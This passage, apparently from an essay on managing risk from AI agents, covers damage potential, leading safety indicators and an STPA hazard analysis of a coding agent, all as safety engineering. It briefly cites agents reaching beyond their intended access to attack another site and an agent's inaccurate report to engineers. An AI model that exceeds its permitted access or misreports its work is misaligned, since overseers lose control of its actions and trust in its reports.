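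They conclude that regulators should sometimes act before they have good evidence. Acting early tends to cause a fixed loss, while the loss from waiting can multiply. Suppose the hosting company gets an alarm that might mean an agent's error is spreading from one customer's server to others. If the alarm is real, the number of damaged servers doubles every hour, from 4 after two hours to 1,024 after ten. Suppose also that only 1 alarm in 100 is real, and that stopping the agent causes the same loss as one damaged server. Waiting from the second hour to the tenth for better evidence would damage 1,020 ÷ 100, or about 10, more servers on average, so the company should stop the agent at once. If the error instead damaged one more server each hour, waiting would damage 8 ÷ 100, or 0.08, more servers on average, and the company should wait.

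The main question, then, is whether harm spreads. Kolt and colleagues suggest judging this by how closely an AI system is connected to other systems, but they don't say how to measure connection. Critics of Perrow's theory made the same complaint about coupling. Kolt and colleagues also take much of their evidence from other fields, such as power grids and pandemics. They don't abandon capability tests. In one of their examples of acting early, a regulator tightens safety standards after preliminary tests suggest a dangerous capability, without waiting for the final results. In practice they would keep the capability threshold and require less proof that a model had crossed it.

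### Damage before anyone can intervene

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, proposes a measure that does not depend on how intelligent a system is. He considers weapons that would choose their own targets and usually work, and asks what would happen when they failed. He defines damage potential as the harm a failing system could do before a person could correct it. This depends on the system's task, surroundings, speed, ammunition and range, and on how long a person takes to respond.

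Scharre gives no formula, but for a system that fails at a steady pace, his definition amounts to this:

damage potential = harm per minute × minutes until someone stops it, up to the most the system can reach

Suppose an agent at the hosting company starts corrupting the records of 200 customers a minute, and an engineer needs 15 minutes to notice and stop it. It would damage the records of 3,000 of the company's 10,000 customers. A model that made the same mistake five times as fast would damage all of them. If the company limited either model to 10 customers a minute, it would damage the records of 150.

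Human supervision helps only if the supervisor has time to act. Scharre writes that a driver who can grab the wheel of a self-driving car at motorway speed in dense traffic has "merely the illusion of control". At low speed, a supervisor can be a real safeguard. Scharre also adds up the damage potential of every copy of a weapon in use, since identical weapons probably share the same flaws.

A company can estimate damage potential before it has seen any failures, which is very useful when failures are too rare to count. But the measure doesn't include how likely failures are. Two agents that could each damage 3,000 customers get the same rating, even if one fails a thousand times as often as the other. The measure also works badly for errors that nobody notices. An agent that slowly corrupts old backups may run for months before anyone thinks to stop it.

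The other arguments reveal two more weaknesses in the calculation. If harm spreads, the damage can continue after the agent is stopped. The calculation also assumes that the company knows what its agent can reach. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were not supposed to be able to reach the internet, so the calculation would have put their damage potential outside the test close to zero. A more capable agent may reach further than its designers intended, which is a good reason to keep testing capability.

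### Watching the assumptions

Since each of these measures misses something, a company could instead monitor the conditions its checks depend on. An engineer's review works only if the engineer has time to read, and a backup works only if the agent can't alter it. When someone changes the model, its permissions or the amount of work, the company can check which of these conditions no longer hold.

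The idea comes from system safety. Leveson (2014), in *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*, notes that earlier attempts to find early warnings of accidents looked for signs that would apply across an industry, such as a maintenance backlog, and had limited success. She proposes deriving the warning signs from the assumptions behind each system's safety design. A Flight Safety Foundation (2018) presentation on the same approach explains that some assumptions are wrong from the start and others become wrong over time. It recommends identifying a system's vulnerabilities, listing the existing controls and their assumptions, choosing an indicator for each, and deciding in advance what to do if it changes.

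On the 737 MAX, for example, Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly to an unwanted activation of MCAS. If the safety plan had included that assumption and a response to evidence against it, someone would have had to act when Boeing's own test pilot reacted slowly.

### Hazard analysis of a coding agent

To find the assumptions, an engineer needs a systematic way to ask how things could go wrong. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one such method, based on Leveson's theory that accidents are failures of control. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical instructions for its four steps. The example below follows them for the hosting company, which wants to let a coding agent change its production database, the live one that customers depend on.

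The analyst begins with the losses that the company and its customers won't accept, which here are the permanent loss of customers' data, a long outage, and the exposure of private information. The analyst then lists hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss if outside conditions were bad enough. One hazard is that the live records are wrong and no usable copy exists. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, in this case that a usable copy must exist before anyone changes live records.

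The analyst then draws the **control structure**, which shows who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. An engineer gives the agent a job, the agent sends commands to the database, and a permission system can refuse them. A separate program makes backups. The database reports results to the agent, and the agent reports to the engineer. The drawing shows a problem, because the engineer learns what happened only from the agent, whose account may be wrong, as it was at Replit.

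**Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst asks how it could cause a hazard if someone gave it, failed to give it, gave it at the wrong time or kept it going for the wrong length of time:

| How the command goes wrong | The agent deletes records | The engineer cuts off the agent's access |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Private data stays after a customer has asked for its removal | The agent keeps deleting records that customers need |
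| Harmful when given | The agent deletes the only copy | The agent stops halfway and leaves the records inconsistent |
| Wrong time or order | The agent deletes records before the backup has finished | The engineer acts after the records have gone |
| Wrong duration | The agent continues past the records it was meant to delete | The engineer restores access before finding the cause |

Finally, the analyst looks for possible causes of each unsafe action. The agent might delete records before the backup finishes because the backup program reports "done" when it has only started. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled people in much the same way. The agent might also mistake a live database for a test database, or a second agent might have postponed the backup to free up computing power. None of these causes requires a broken part, and a test of the agent alone would probably miss all three.

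Each cause suggests a safeguard. The database could refuse large deletions unless the company has successfully restored a backup within the past day. Each safeguard also has assumptions, which the company can write down with the events that should make it check them again:

| Check | Assumption | Trigger for reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer approves every large change | The engineer has at least six minutes to read each one | Requests exceed 400 a week per engineer |
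| Backups | The agent cannot alter them, and they work | The agent gets a new permission, or a trial restore fails |
| Trial run on a copy of the database | The copy behaves like the live database | Someone changes either one, or assigns a larger job than any in the trials |
| Permission system | The agent cannot obtain another user's password | A new model gets past the barrier in a test |
| Engineer on call can stop the agent | The engineer acts before it damages 150 customers | The agent works faster, or responses take longer |
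| AI reviewer | It does not share the agent's mistakes | The company replaces either model |

The figure of 400 is a 40-hour week divided into six-minute reviews.

### Widening authority in stages

A company can use the same list to decide when to give the agent more permissions. The agent might start by reading the database and suggesting changes for an engineer to make. It could then change records for a few customers, later for many, and finally delete data. Before each stage, the company would check the assumptions that stage relies on. It would start any new model at the first stage.

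The company can use damage potential to set the size of each stage. If it can restore 50 customers' data in a day and will accept a day of repairs, no failure should reach more than 50 customers before someone stops it. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to stop the agent, the agent should change no more than about three customers' records a minute.

This is the gradual process that Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to follow anyway, except that the company commits to it before competitors put pressure on it. But if each of four stages takes six weeks, a new model needs 24 weeks to reach full authority. The company in the example replaces its model every six months, so it would have to skip some models or shorten the stages. Small stages also can't test everything, since engineers who easily review 50 changes a week may stop reading properly at 2,000.

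### What published analyses have found

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) notes that the leading developers' safety policies mention workshops and expert discussions but describe no systematic way of finding hazards. Mylius used STPA to analyse an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. He found several ways each command could become unsafe, with causes that a less structured search might miss. He recommends using STPA in addition to capability thresholds.

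Mylius also cites a trial at Google, which aimed to keep ordinary services running and did not involve AI agents. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that the company had missed. If it had known about them earlier, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the time they spent, though it relies on a judgement about what would have happened.

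Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted the method to an agent that moves clashing appointments and emails the people affected. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. The calendar and the email program both work correctly, but the harm comes from using one after the other.

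Doshi and colleagues turn the resulting requirements into rules that separate software would enforce, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. The software would block some actions, require others, allow safe ones, and request confirmation for uncertain or high-stakes ones. For the hosting company, it could block changes to backups, require a fresh copy before any large change, let the agent read most records freely, and ask an engineer to confirm a large deletion. People would be asked for approval less often, and only when something could be lost.

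Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in a mathematical model of the calendar agent, using a program that searched every sequence of actions up to a set length. Without the rules, the program quickly found sequences that leaked private information. With them, it found none, and the agent could still move appointments and notify people. This is much stronger evidence than a few thousand test runs without a leak, but it applies only to the model, and they had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules. The rules also rely on accurate labels, so a private appointment wrongly marked "public" could still be leaked. They suit agents with a narrow job, because it is hard to say precisely what a general-purpose assistant must never do.

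*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to software that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. The 2026 study found hazards in the software around the model, including an unlogged request to the model and a report emailed with unresolved errors. Two parts of one analysis could also come from different versions of the model without anyone noticing. A company that uses AI to find the assumptions behind its checks would have to include that AI tool in the analysis.

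These studies show that the method finds plausible hazards. A better test of whether it prevents accidents would be to give it to some teams and not others, then compare their incidents over the following years.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

STPA users find only the hazards they can trace from their drawing of the system, and a trigger protects only against the failure of a listed assumption. Scharre reports that eight American F-22 fighter jets lost all their computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, and that the air force nearly lost the aircraft. Everyone knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed how the software would respond to it.

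AI developers have missed equally simple things. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to exchange more than a handful of messages with it. They could have listed "conversations will be short" as an assumption only if they had noticed they were making it.

A longer list of assumptions does not solve the problem. Two changes that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, and thirty assumptions form 435 pairs. If every minor update leads to a full review, people will soon fill in the forms without thinking. Systems also change after the analysis. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) acknowledges this limit in its own method and suggests that AI could search a system's live records for new hazards.

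Kolt and colleagues argue that detailed rules can never anticipate every situation in a complex system, so they prefer broad standards that leave regulators room for judgement. A company could similarly let any engineer stop the agent for a reason that isn't on the list.

A limit on damage is especially useful here because it works even if no one knows why the agent will fail. If the hosting company allows changes to only three customers' records a minute, the limit protects the rest whether the agent fails because of a bad backup or a date nobody thought about. But the limit works only if the agent can't remove it.
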